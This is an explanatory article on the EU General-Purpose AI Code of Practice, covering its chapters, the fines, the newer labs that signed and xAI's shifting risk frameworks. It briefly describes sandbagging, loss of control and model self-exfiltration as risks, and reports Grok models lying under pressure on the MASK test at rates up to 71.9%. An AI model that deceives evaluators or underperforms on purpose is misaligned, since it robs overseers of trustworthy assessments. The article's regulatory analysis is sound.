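# Signatures of newer AI labs on the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

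## The AI Act, the code of practice and the newer labs that have signed

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025 and keeps a public list of signatories. The code has three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In September 2026 the list included three AI labs that were clearly founded in 2023 or later. Mistral AI of Paris and Black Forest Labs of Freiburg, Germany, signed the whole code. xAI, Elon Musk's American AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter.

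The code is voluntary, but the duties behind it bind any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whether or not it signs. Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced that it would not sign and still fell under the same obligations from 2 August 2025, as Kroet pointed out in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Signing is therefore a choice about how to prove compliance.

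### Models and providers

The AI Act distinguishes models, which are trained networks, from systems, which are products that run on them, such as chatbots or programs that sort job applications. The European Commission (2024) set out the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model when it invited participants to help draft the code. Such a model "displays significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. The definition mentions training on a large amount of data with self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of the data, without labels from people. It covers a language model that one customer builds into a tutoring app and another into a legal search tool, however the developer releases the model. It would not cover a network that only detects fractures in X-ray images.

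The duties fall on the provider, meaning a person or body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, "whether for payment or free of charge". This definition appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act after the changes of July 2026. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity.

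A company that gives its model away still counts as a provider, as does one based outside the EU. xAI in California and Mistral AI in Paris have the same duties for whatever they supply to European customers. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a young lab that has raised money and trained models but released nothing will generally have no provider's duties yet. According to the European Commission's answers about its guidelines on the Act, a company can have duties even for a model it only builds into a product, or uses in internal processes that are essential to a service for others. The Commission also says that a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases.

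### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The supervisor is the AI Office, a department of the Commission. In the consolidated text that the Commission publishes as *Article 53*, a provider must

- draw up technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, keep it up to date, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
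- give companies that want to build the model into their own systems enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own obligations under the Act;
- put in place a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect the notices by which rightsholders opt out of text and data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

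A provider is exempt from the first two duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights (the numerical values produced by training), the architecture and information on how to use the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

Systemic risk is the Act's term for dangers specific to the most capable models. The definition that artificialintelligenceact.eu prints alongside *Article 55* covers risks with a significant impact on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products that rely on the model. Nobody can measure this directly, so the Act uses the amount of training computation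 as a proxy. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the code, the law presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second would take about 317 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand such chips would take a little under twelve days.

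The threshold is a presumption. The Commission can also designate further models as posing systemic risk, based on criteria that include capability evaluation results, the number of users and the model's access to tools, according to another set of answers from the European Commission.

For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties to those of Article 53. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model cause harm. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, release or use. It must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack. A provider must also notify the AI Office when it is going to place such a model on the market.

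The Act gives little detail on how to meet these obligations. Article 55, for example, requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" but doesn't specify how to measure adequacy. A company could try to work out for itself what would satisfy the regulator, but the code exists to give it something more definite to follow.

### How the code came about

Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice, and to aim for codes that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Office may invite providers and national authorities to take part, with support from industry, academics, civil society groups and independent experts. The codes should contain commitments or measures, and the Office should aim to have participants report regularly on what they have done, with allowance for differences in size. The codes were due by 2 May 2025. If no adequate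 code existed by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules.

The process opened in July 2024. The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting. They produced drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text followed in July 2025, almost ten weeks after the statutory date. At publication, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) put the number of participants at over 1,000, including model providers, small companies, academics, AI safety experts, rightsholders and civil society organisations. The July 2026 version of the Commission's questions and answers puts it at over 1,400, and also lists more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. These figures don't show whose comments changed the text. But providers took part, so a lab that signed in August 2025 may well have helped to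 shape the terms it accepted.

The code is closer to three documents than one, and different experts wrote its three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 of the AI Act and concern all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few providers with the most advanced models. This division made it practical for xAI to sign only part of the code.

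The code became an official route to compliance only after the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, judged it adequate. The Commission announced this on 1 August 2025, one day before the fallback date, and released the first list of signatories at the same time, as MLex reported in *AI Act's code of practice as official compliance tool confirmed* (2025). Providers may now rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical specification from its standards bodies. Providers who follow neither the code nor such a standard must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. Article 56 also allows the Commission to approve a code by a formal legal act and give it general validity throughout the EU, but the August 2025 judgement covered only adequacy.

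### The timetable and the fines

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for models placed on the market from that date. During the first year the Commission could not fine providers for breaking them, and the AI Office promised to treat signatories who had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, began on 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

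One lab can thus have two models with different compliance deadlines. For example, if it released one in May 2025 and a successor in October 2025, the older model has until August 2027 to comply, while the newer one had to comply from its release. Since August 2026, any failure of the newer model to comply has exposed the lab to a fine.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended the Act to postpone several deadlines for high-risk AI systems but left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. According to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the amendment also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. A lab that runs a chatbot on its own model now answers to the AI Office for both. In November 2026, the Commission requested more information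 from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

Article 101 sets the ceiling for fines. In the wording that artificialintelligenceact.eu gives in *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently broken the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If T is that turnover, the maximum is

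max(0.03 × T, €15 million).

For a lab with an annual turnover of €100 million, 3% is €3 million, so the maximum fine is the higher fixed sum of €15 million. For a lab with €2 billion, the maximum is 3%, or €60 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the maximum stays at €15 million, which is a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is. It equals 15% of annual turnover for the lab with €100 million and 150% for one with €10 million. Actual fines could be far lower, but a start-up with little revenue still has more at stake in proportion to its size than the large American companies do.

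### The newer labs on the list

Here, a newer lab is a company founded in 2023 or later that trains its own general-purpose AI models or has said that it will. This definition excludes OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021. Mistral AI and xAI both began in spring 2023, so neither could have been a reaction to the crisis at OpenAI that November, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within a week. Black Forest Labs, which makes image-generating models, followed in 2024.

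The second half of the definition matters because companies that have no model can sign the code, so a signature does not prove that a company trains models. Any provider "or potential future provider" may sign, according to the European Commission's answers on the signing procedure. The company submits a form signed by someone with the authority to bind it, such as a senior executive. There is no deadline, although the Commission asked providers with existing models to sign before 1 August 2025.

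The Commission does not publish the date of each signature and warns that new names may take a while to appear, but successive versions of its web page narrow the dates down. The first version, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) as it stood on 4 August 2025, had 26 companies on the main list and xAI in a separate note. By 17 April 2026 the Commission's main list had 28 companies, with Black Forest Labs among the additions. On 1 August 2026 it had 21, after some small companies had dropped off and AI Studio Delta had joined. The list of 9 September 2026 included all the companies in the table. It had the same 21 names, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter.

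| Company | Year founded | Chapters signed | First listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | 2023 | All three | 1 August 2025 |
| xAI | 2023 | Safety and Security only | 1 August 2025 |
| Black Forest Labs | 2024 | All three | Between 4 August 2025 and 17 April 2026 |
| Pleias | Not established | All three | By 4 August 2025 |
| Dweve | Not established | All three | By 4 August 2025 |
| Open Hippo | Not established | All three | By 4 August 2025 |
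| AI Studio Delta | Not established | All three | Between 17 April and 1 August 2026 |

The companies in the first three rows count as newer labs. The other four are only candidates, because the Commission's page doesn't give their founding years or describe what they do. If all four are young companies with their own models, the number of newer labs on the list would rise from three to seven.

"All three" means only that the Commission lists a company without excluding a chapter. Under Article 56, a provider whose models pose no systemic risk may limit its adherence to the Article 53 duties unless it expressly asks to join the full code, and the Commission's answers on signing describe the Safety and Security chapter as optional for such providers. For a small lab with no model near the 10^25 threshold, that chapter may have little or no practical effect. The public list puts every company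 except xAI under one heading, so it does not show which providers took the option to leave the chapter out.

In 2026 the European Commission also gathered signatures for a separate code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which can be confused with the general-purpose code. It covers the marking and labelling of what AI systems produce and is based on Article 50 of the Act. Black Forest Labs and Dweve have signed both codes, but signing the transparency code does not commit a company to anything under the general-purpose code.

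## What signing each chapter commits a lab to

The code contains twelve commitments, one each in the Transparency and Copyright chapters and ten in the Safety and Security chapter. Each commitment has a set of measures describing what a signatory will do in practice. The amount of work involved depends largely on the lab's models, because the ten safety and security commitments apply only to models with systemic risk.

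### The Transparency chapter

The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) covers the documentation that Article 53 requires. A signatory promises to have the documentation ready when it places a model on the market, to keep it up to date, to give the relevant parts to those entitled to them, and to protect the records from errors and tampering. It can fill in a template, the *Model Documentation Form*, or record the same information in its own format.

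The form starts with basic facts such as the model's name, release date, licence and intended uses. It also covers the architecture, the types of input and output, and the training process. The training section includes data sources, methods for detecting illegal content and bias, and the computation and energy used. Most answers can be short. The recommended length is 20 words for the architecture and 400 for the main stages of training.

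Three groups may see the information, in different levels of detail: the AI Office, national authorities, and downstream providers, which are companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems. For a model with 73 billion parameters, the AI Office can get the figure to two significant digits, while the other two groups get only a range, in this case 50 to 100 billion. The AI Office can also see how much computation the training took, while national authorities can see only the order of magnitude and downstream providers don't get the figure at all. Downstream providers do learn what kinds of sources the training data came from, but only the AI Office and national authorities can see how the lab obtained and selected the data.

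A signatory gives downstream providers the part of the documentation meant for them without waiting for a request. To get documentation, the AI Office must submit a request stating its legal basis and purpose, and it may ask only for items strictly necessary for its work. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office. The authorities must keep what they receive confidential.

The lab also publishes contact details for requests and normally answers further questions from downstream providers within 14 days. It keeps old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model reached the market. The chapter encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the information but doesn't require it, so outsiders may never see a completed form. As under the Act, these measures don't apply to open-source models that meet the Act's conditions and pose no systemic risk.

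### The Copyright chapter

EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining. It allows people to copy works to which they have lawful access, unless the rightsholder has expressly opted out. Signatories commit to particular contents for the copyright policy that the Act requires. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises the five measures:

- The lab writes a single policy document for all its general-purpose models on the EU market, keeps it up to date, and makes specific people responsible for it. The chapter encourages the lab to publish a summary.
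- When it collects data from the web, the lab copies only content that it can lawfully access. Its crawlers (programs that download web pages automatically) must not get round paywalls, and must skip websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers.
- The crawlers obey robots.txt, a file in which a website states what automated visitors may not collect. They also respect other widely adopted machine-readable opt-outs. The lab tells rightsholders which crawlers it uses and how they handle these signals.
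- The lab builds in proportionate technical safeguards to stop its models from reproducing protected training content unlawfully, and it forbids infringing uses in its terms. For an open-source model, a warning in the documentation takes the place of the ban.
- Rightsholders get a named contact point and a way to complain electronically. The lab must deal with well-founded complaints diligently and within a reasonable time.

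The crawling measures cover only crawlers that the lab runs or has others run for it. If the lab downloads a dataset that someone else has already compiled, copyright law still applies, but the measures don't govern how that party collected the material. Following the chapter helps a lab show the AI Office that it has the copyright policy the Act requires, but doesn't guarantee that the lab complies with copyright law. The courts decide whether a lab has infringed copyright, so a publisher can still sue a signatory that has carried out all five measures.

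### Safety and security before a model's release

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out the ten remaining commitments in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. In a hypothetical example, a lab is training a language model called Heron, which it plans to release on 1 September 2027. On 3 May 2027, the lab realises that the training run will exceed 10^25 operations and notifies the Commission, as the Act requires of any provider.

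Commitment 1 is to adopt a Safety and Security Framework, in which the lab explains how it manages systemic risk. The lab must approve its Framework within four weeks of the notification, which means by 31 May, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. In the Framework the lab sets out

- the points at which it will run quick tests on Heron during and after training, for example each time the training computation doubles;
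- the level of risk it considers acceptable, and why;
- the safeguards it will need as its models become more capable;
- its forecast of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far;
- any process by which governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead with a model;
- the people responsible for each part of the work.

The lab reviews the Framework at least once every twelve months after release, or sooner if it has reason to doubt that the Framework is adequate or that staff are following it. The lab records each change to the Framework and the reason for it.

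Next, the lab identifies the systemic risks that Heron could pose (Commitment 2). It has to consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It has some discretion over which risks in these broad categories are relevant to Heron, but every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess the following four:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: the model could make it much easier to carry out attacks with such weapons or materials, increase the damage they do, or contribute to accidents.
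- Loss of control: people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model could enable sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, for example by finding software vulnerabilities automatically.
- Harmful manipulation: someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

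For each risk, the lab writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. One for cyber offence might describe a criminal group using Heron to break into a water company's control systems.

Under Commitment 3, the lab analyses each risk. It gathers evidence from sources such as research papers and incident databases, and it tests Heron. The tests can include red-teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a dangerous task with the model's help. The lab also works out, step by step, how each scenario could unfold, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, using either numbers or labels such as "moderate".

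Poor testing could make Heron look safer than it is, so the lab must try to bring out the model's full abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it could. It must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test. The chapter describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. If the lab has searched early and still can't find qualified evaluators, it may go ahead without them, but it must account for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk.

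Commitment 4 requires the lab to decide whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four named risks, the lab defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that Heron has not reached. For cyber offence, a model in the lowest tier might help with known attacks, one in the next tier might find new vulnerabilities in common software, and one in the highest might break into a well-defended network unaided. The lab allows a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. It may continue to develop, sell or use Heron only if it judges each risk and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as delaying or restricting the release, strengthening the safeguards, and repeating the assessment.

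CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that labs choose their own level of acceptable risk. It argued that the tiers still constrain them, since a lab that has defined its thresholds in advance can't flexibly adjust its risk tolerance just before a release. This slightly overstates the constraint, because a signatory may revise its Framework and the chapter doesn't forbid raising a threshold. But the signatory would have to justify the new threshold and send the AI Office the revised Framework and its reasons, so the regulator would know about the change.

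Commitment 5 covers safety mitigations, which reduce the chance that the model causes harm. The lab could remove dangerous material from the training data, train Heron to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or initially give access only to vetted users. The safeguards have to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them and suit the way the lab releases the model. A filter on the lab's servers doesn't apply to a downloaded copy of Heron, so a lab that publishes the model's weights needs other protections.

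Commitment 6 covers security mitigations, which protect the model from theft and unauthorised access. The lab states which attackers it intends to withstand, and these must include insiders and outside groups without state backing. The glossary describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The chapter lists measures such as encrypting the weights, keeping a register of every copy, checking the backgrounds of staff with access, and using isolated computing environments to stop a model from copying itself to outside systems. A lab can substitute other measures if they achieve the same purpose.

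These security measures apply only until the lab publishes or securely deletes the weights. A model is also exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. A lab that releases open weights may therefore have much less to do under this commitment than one that keeps its best model private.

### Reports, responsibilities and incidents

By the day of release, 1 September, the lab must give the AI Office a Model Report on Heron (Commitment 7). In it, the lab explains in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions they would no longer be acceptable. The report includes the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each, so that the AI Office can form its own view. The lab also describes the safeguards and their limitations, the principles Heron is meant to follow, and its plans for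 developing the model over the next six months. The lab may redact the report only where national security law requires it.

If the AI Office considers the lab to be acting in good faith, the lab may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, or by 22 September in this example. It must still send an interim version without delay, with its reasons for proceeding and any major changes in the wider risks. It must later update the report if something seriously undermines its case for release. If the lab makes a change that triggers an update, it must complete the update before customers get the changed model. While Heron is among the lab's most capable models on the market, the lab must also send an update at least every six months, unless, for example, the model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed.

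Commitment 8 requires the lab to assign responsibility for overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. In a large company, a board committee might oversee the work, the head of research manage the risks, a chief risk officer monitor them, and an internal auditor check the whole process. The chapter presumes that such an arrangement is sufficient for a large lab only if the lab keeps the monitoring role separate from research and product development.

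The lab must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The chapter's examples include not retaliating against employees who report systemic risks to the authorities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how to interpret this commitment. It focuses on the division of responsibilities because it identifies this as the area most in need of clarification, and it gives labs a detailed checklist.

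After release, the lab monitors how people use Heron and gives outside evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The lab may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the chapter's rules of conduct, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

Commitment 9 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities. The deadlines run from when the lab learns or reasonably suspects that Heron was directly or indirectly involved.

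| Consequence of the incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Suppose that on 10 January 2028 the lab learns that attackers used Heron to cause lasting damage to a city's water supply. Its first report is due by 12 January and covers the harm, the known chain of events and the lab's response. The lab then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Within 60 days of resolving it, the lab sends a final report that analyses the causes. It keeps the records for at least five years. Signatories agree that reporting an incident is not an admission of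 wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report.

Commitment 10 covers further documentation and publication. The lab keeps detailed records of Heron's design, evaluations and safeguards until at least September 2037, ten years after release. It publishes summaries of its Framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information. CSET criticised this condition because it limits public scrutiny. The condition also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a signatory is complying. A lab that has published no Model Report may have broken its commitment, or it may have sent the AI Office a full report and decided that publication was unnecessary.

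The chapter has lighter rules for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. If the lab later releases a smaller version of Heron that scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks, and it knows of nothing else that would materially increase the risk, it does not need outside evaluators, six-monthly updates or a published summary for that version. A model that was on the market before July 2025 can also serve as the point of comparison. Small and medium-sized companies, and small mid-caps (the next size category up), may write less detailed Model Reports and can ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation.

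### What the law requires without a signature

The Act would require much of what the lab does for Heron even if the lab had not signed the code. The table separates the duties in the Act from the more specific promises in the code.

| Subject | Required by the Act | Added by signing |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Technical documentation for the authorities, and information for downstream providers | A public contact point, a 14-day limit for answers and ten-year storage |
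| Copyright | A policy for complying with EU law and respecting opt-outs | Rules for crawlers, safeguards on outputs and a complaints procedure |
| Training data | A public summary on the AI Office's template | No separate commitment |
| Systemic risk | Evaluation, assessment and mitigation | A Framework, four named risks, risk tiers and outside evaluators |
| Security | An adequate level of protection | A stated set of attackers to withstand, and listed measures or equivalents |
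| Serious incidents | Reports without undue delay | Fixed deadlines, regular updates and a final report |

The last three rows apply only to models with systemic risk. The European Commission notes in its answers about the guidelines that providers based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they place a model on the market.

Signing also affects which documents companies have to file. The page for the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists notifications of systemic-risk models and reports of serious incidents for providers in general. Signatories of the Safety and Security chapter also submit Frameworks and Model Reports, while companies that haven't signed the code instead submit a report on how they intend to comply with the Act.

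### How the Commission treats signatories

A signature changes how the Commission supervises a provider. In its answers on signing, the European Commission (2025) says that if a provider adheres to the code, the Commission will focus enforcement on monitoring that adherence. A signatory knows in advance which measures the AI Office will look at, whereas a provider with its own approach first has to explain why that approach is sufficient. The Commission also promises signatories "increased trust" because they are open about how they comply.

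The Commission's guidelines rule out a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators would assume that a company following the code complies with the Act, as the news site PYMNTS reported. CSET, by contrast, wrote that signatories would enjoy this presumption. According to the guidelines, the AI Office may take adherence into account in its monitoring, and may count a company's commitments in its favour when it sets a fine. The code's own objectives also state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

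Signatories also benefited from a good-faith allowance in the first year. The Commission gave the cybersecurity measures as an example of measures that might take time to put into practice. In a separate set of answers, it said it would not accuse signatories of violating the Act while they were still catching up. A lab that signs now can't count on the same allowance.

The European Commission says signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. The taskforce lets them regularly discuss with the regulator what the measures mean.

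### Partial signature, refusal and withdrawal

Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers told they can opt out*, reported that on 17 July 2025 the Commission confirmed providers could sign individual chapters instead of the whole code. This went further than the wording of the Act, which expressly provides only for companies without systemic-risk models to limit themselves to the Article 53 duties. The Act doesn't mention the reverse case, in which a company signs only the Safety and Security chapter, as xAI did.

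A lab that opts out of a chapter loses the benefits of signing it but still has all the legal duties the chapter covers. For example, a lab that hasn't signed the Copyright chapter still needs a copyright policy and must show by other adequate means that the policy complies with the Act.

A company that rejects the whole code, as Meta did, is in this position for all its duties. The European Commission expects it to report the measures it has taken and explain how they ensure compliance. It can do this with a gap analysis, which compares those measures with the ones in the code. If the lab behind Heron hadn't signed, for instance, it might report that it uses only its own staff to evaluate the model. It would then have to explain why this is enough, when signatories normally use outside evaluators too.

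Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, so that the AI Office can run its own evaluations. The Commission says this is because it will know less about how these companies comply and will typically need more detail, including about changes to a model after release. It says only that they "may" face more requests, so the burden of staying out depends on how the AI Office uses its powers.

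A signatory can withdraw at any time. The Commission's answers mention no notice period or penalty, but the company would still be subject to the Act and would have to demonstrate compliance in some other way. A signature on the July 2025 text does not automatically extend to later versions of the code. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any update, which they can decline.

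### The dispute over whether the code exceeds the Act

Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) wrote in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that the code was at the centre of "heated discussions". A recurring complaint was that the drafters were using a voluntary document to introduce obligations that legislators had never adopted. Industry critics of the second draft said that it went far beyond what the Act called for and revived ideas that legislators had rejected.

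IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions* (2025) quoted the technology trade association CCIA, which said that the final code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". This is a slightly different objection, since a burdensome rule can still be within the law. The drafters had by then cut the safety and security commitments from sixteen in the March 2025 draft to ten, but fewer commitments don't necessarily mean less work.

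The European Commission replies that the code "does not impose obligations" and helps providers meet their existing duties without extending them. There is a good case for this view, since signing is voluntary, signatories can leave, and many of the measures make vague terms in the Act specific. For example, Article 55 requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", and two days is a plausible reading when an incident has crippled a power grid.

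Other measures are harder to derive from Article 55, which doesn't mention forecasts of future capabilities, limits on how long a lab may delay the publication of outside research, or the separation of risk monitoring from product development. The drafters could defend these as sensible ways to assess and mitigate risk, which the article does require. The Act still allows a company to argue that it can meet that duty without them.

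A non-signatory has less freedom in practice than on paper, because a gap analysis compares its measures with the code even though it rejected the code. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* offers some evidence that the AI Office makes this comparison. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, concluded from the first requests in August 2026 that the Office expects companies either to have signed or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If Mätzler is right, a non-signatory can choose different measures, but they have to address much the same subjects as the code. The Commission is right that the code adds no formal obligations, but its critics have reason to say that the code affects companies that never agreed to it.

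CSET judged that the Safety and Security chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices", meaning those of July 2025, and considered this a strength. Its judgment suggests that full compliance would have required real changes at many labs with systemic-risk models, but doesn't settle whether the chapter goes beyond the Act.

### Full signatures by labs without a systemic-risk model

Signing the full Code commits a lab to far less if none of its models pose systemic risk. The Safety and Security chapter defines "model" as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. If a lab's largest model took 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold, and the Commission hasn't designated it as posing systemic risk, the chapter's requirements normally don't apply. The lab doesn't have to submit a Model Report, and the deadlines for the Framework and incident reports don't start.

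Such a lab can apply the chapter voluntarily. The European Commission then expects it to specify which models it will apply the measures to. A small lab that names its main model takes on work that the law doesn't require. The public list doesn't record these choices, so a full signature alone doesn't show that a lab has made one.

The Transparency chapter may also have little effect, because the lab is exempt from the documentation measures if it releases all its models under open-source licences that meet the Act's conditions. In that case, signing all three chapters commits it in practice only to the five copyright measures, unless it has volunteered for more. The lab behind Heron has the same entry on the Commission's list, but it would have to assess the four named risks, bring in outside evaluators and hold back its model if it judged the risks unacceptable.

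If a smaller lab signs the Safety and Security chapter and later trains a model above the threshold, the chapter's ten commitments apply to that model. The lab can withdraw before it crosses the threshold.

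## xAI: signing only the safety and security chapter

On 31 July 2025, two days before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, xAI announced on X that it would sign the code's Safety and Security chapter. In the statement, quoted in Shah's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, xAI wrote that it "supports AI safety", but that other parts of the Act and the code contained requirements that were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". The Act binds xAI whichever chapters it signs. xAI also called the copyright provisions an over-reach, but did not name the requirements it thought would harm innovation. It did not reply when Reuters asked, outside office hours, whether it would sign the other two chapters.

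The European Commission names xAI in a note below the main list of signatories. According to the note, xAI has to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright "via alternative adequate means".

Two weeks before the announcement, Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI had released its newest model without a system card, the safety report that leading labs usually publish at release. xAI said only that it had run its own evaluations.

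### What xAI has to prove by other means

xAI still has to meet the duties of Article 53, but in its own way. It owes three things:

- Model documentation, for the authorities and for companies that build on Grok. xAI can choose its own format, but it has to persuade the AI Office that nothing is missing.
- A copyright policy. xAI doesn't have to publish it, and it has not promised to follow the code's rules on crawlers, safeguards on outputs or complaints.
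- A public summary of training content, which signatories owe too.

The public can directly check only the summary. xAI's system cards, which it calls model cards, give customers some of the information they need, such as a model's accepted input types and intended uses, but do not replace the full technical file.

Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so xAI has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance, but new models get no such delay.

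### The risk frameworks of 2025 and 2026

xAI (2025) had already published a draft risk framework in February 2025. On 20 August, three weeks after the announcement, xAI (2025) followed it with a finished *Risk Management Framework*. It covers malicious use and loss of control, and sets one numerical limit for each. xAI would release a model only if

- the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set that xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio;
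- the model lied less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that the framework would reduce very little risk, and that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could lead to catastrophe. The framework's MASK limit was also easy to meet, because it was just above the rate at which Grok 4, the model xAI was already selling, lied (43% of the time, by xAI's own later figures).

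Even so, xAI soon released a model that exceeded the company's limit on dishonesty. In a coda to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* on the forum LessWrong, the same critic pointed out that Grok Code Fast 1, announced a week after the framework, had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI did not directly acknowledge exceeding the limit. It argued that the result was not a serious concern because the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous fields and people would use it mainly for programming.

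That may be a reasonable view of a small coding model. If the model was below the threshold for systemic risk, the chapter didn't apply to it. But a limit does little to restrain a company if the company drops it after the first inconvenient result, which is why the chapter has signatories define their criteria beforehand.

On 30 December, xAI (2025) reissued the document as its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, which it said complied with SB 53, California's law on transparency in frontier AI. xAI kept both numerical limits but replaced its own definition of a catastrophe (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage) with the law's, which starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It also added periodic audits of whether staff were following the framework.

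The third version took effect on 30 June 2026, about a month before the AI Office could begin to impose fines. In it, xAI (2026) adopted much of the chapter's vocabulary and credited it in footnotes. xAI now goes through the identification, analysis and acceptance of risks, as does METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample document based mainly on the chapter. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models. xAI names all four risks that signatories must assess, and promises to fully assess its frontier models at least once a year and to proceed with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable.

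The June 2026 version also removed both numerical limits and the names of the tests xAI would use. The critic on LessWrong could show that xAI had broken its framework in 2025 because the figure in the model card was higher than the limit in the framework. Nobody outside the company and the AI Office could make that comparison with the June 2026 version, although it follows the safety and security chapter much more closely.

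### The model cards

xAI promises on its *Trust & Safety* page to publish detailed model cards for each of its frontier models. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared on 20 August 2025, at least a month after the model. Later cards came faster. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) followed on 19 September, and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) on 17 November.

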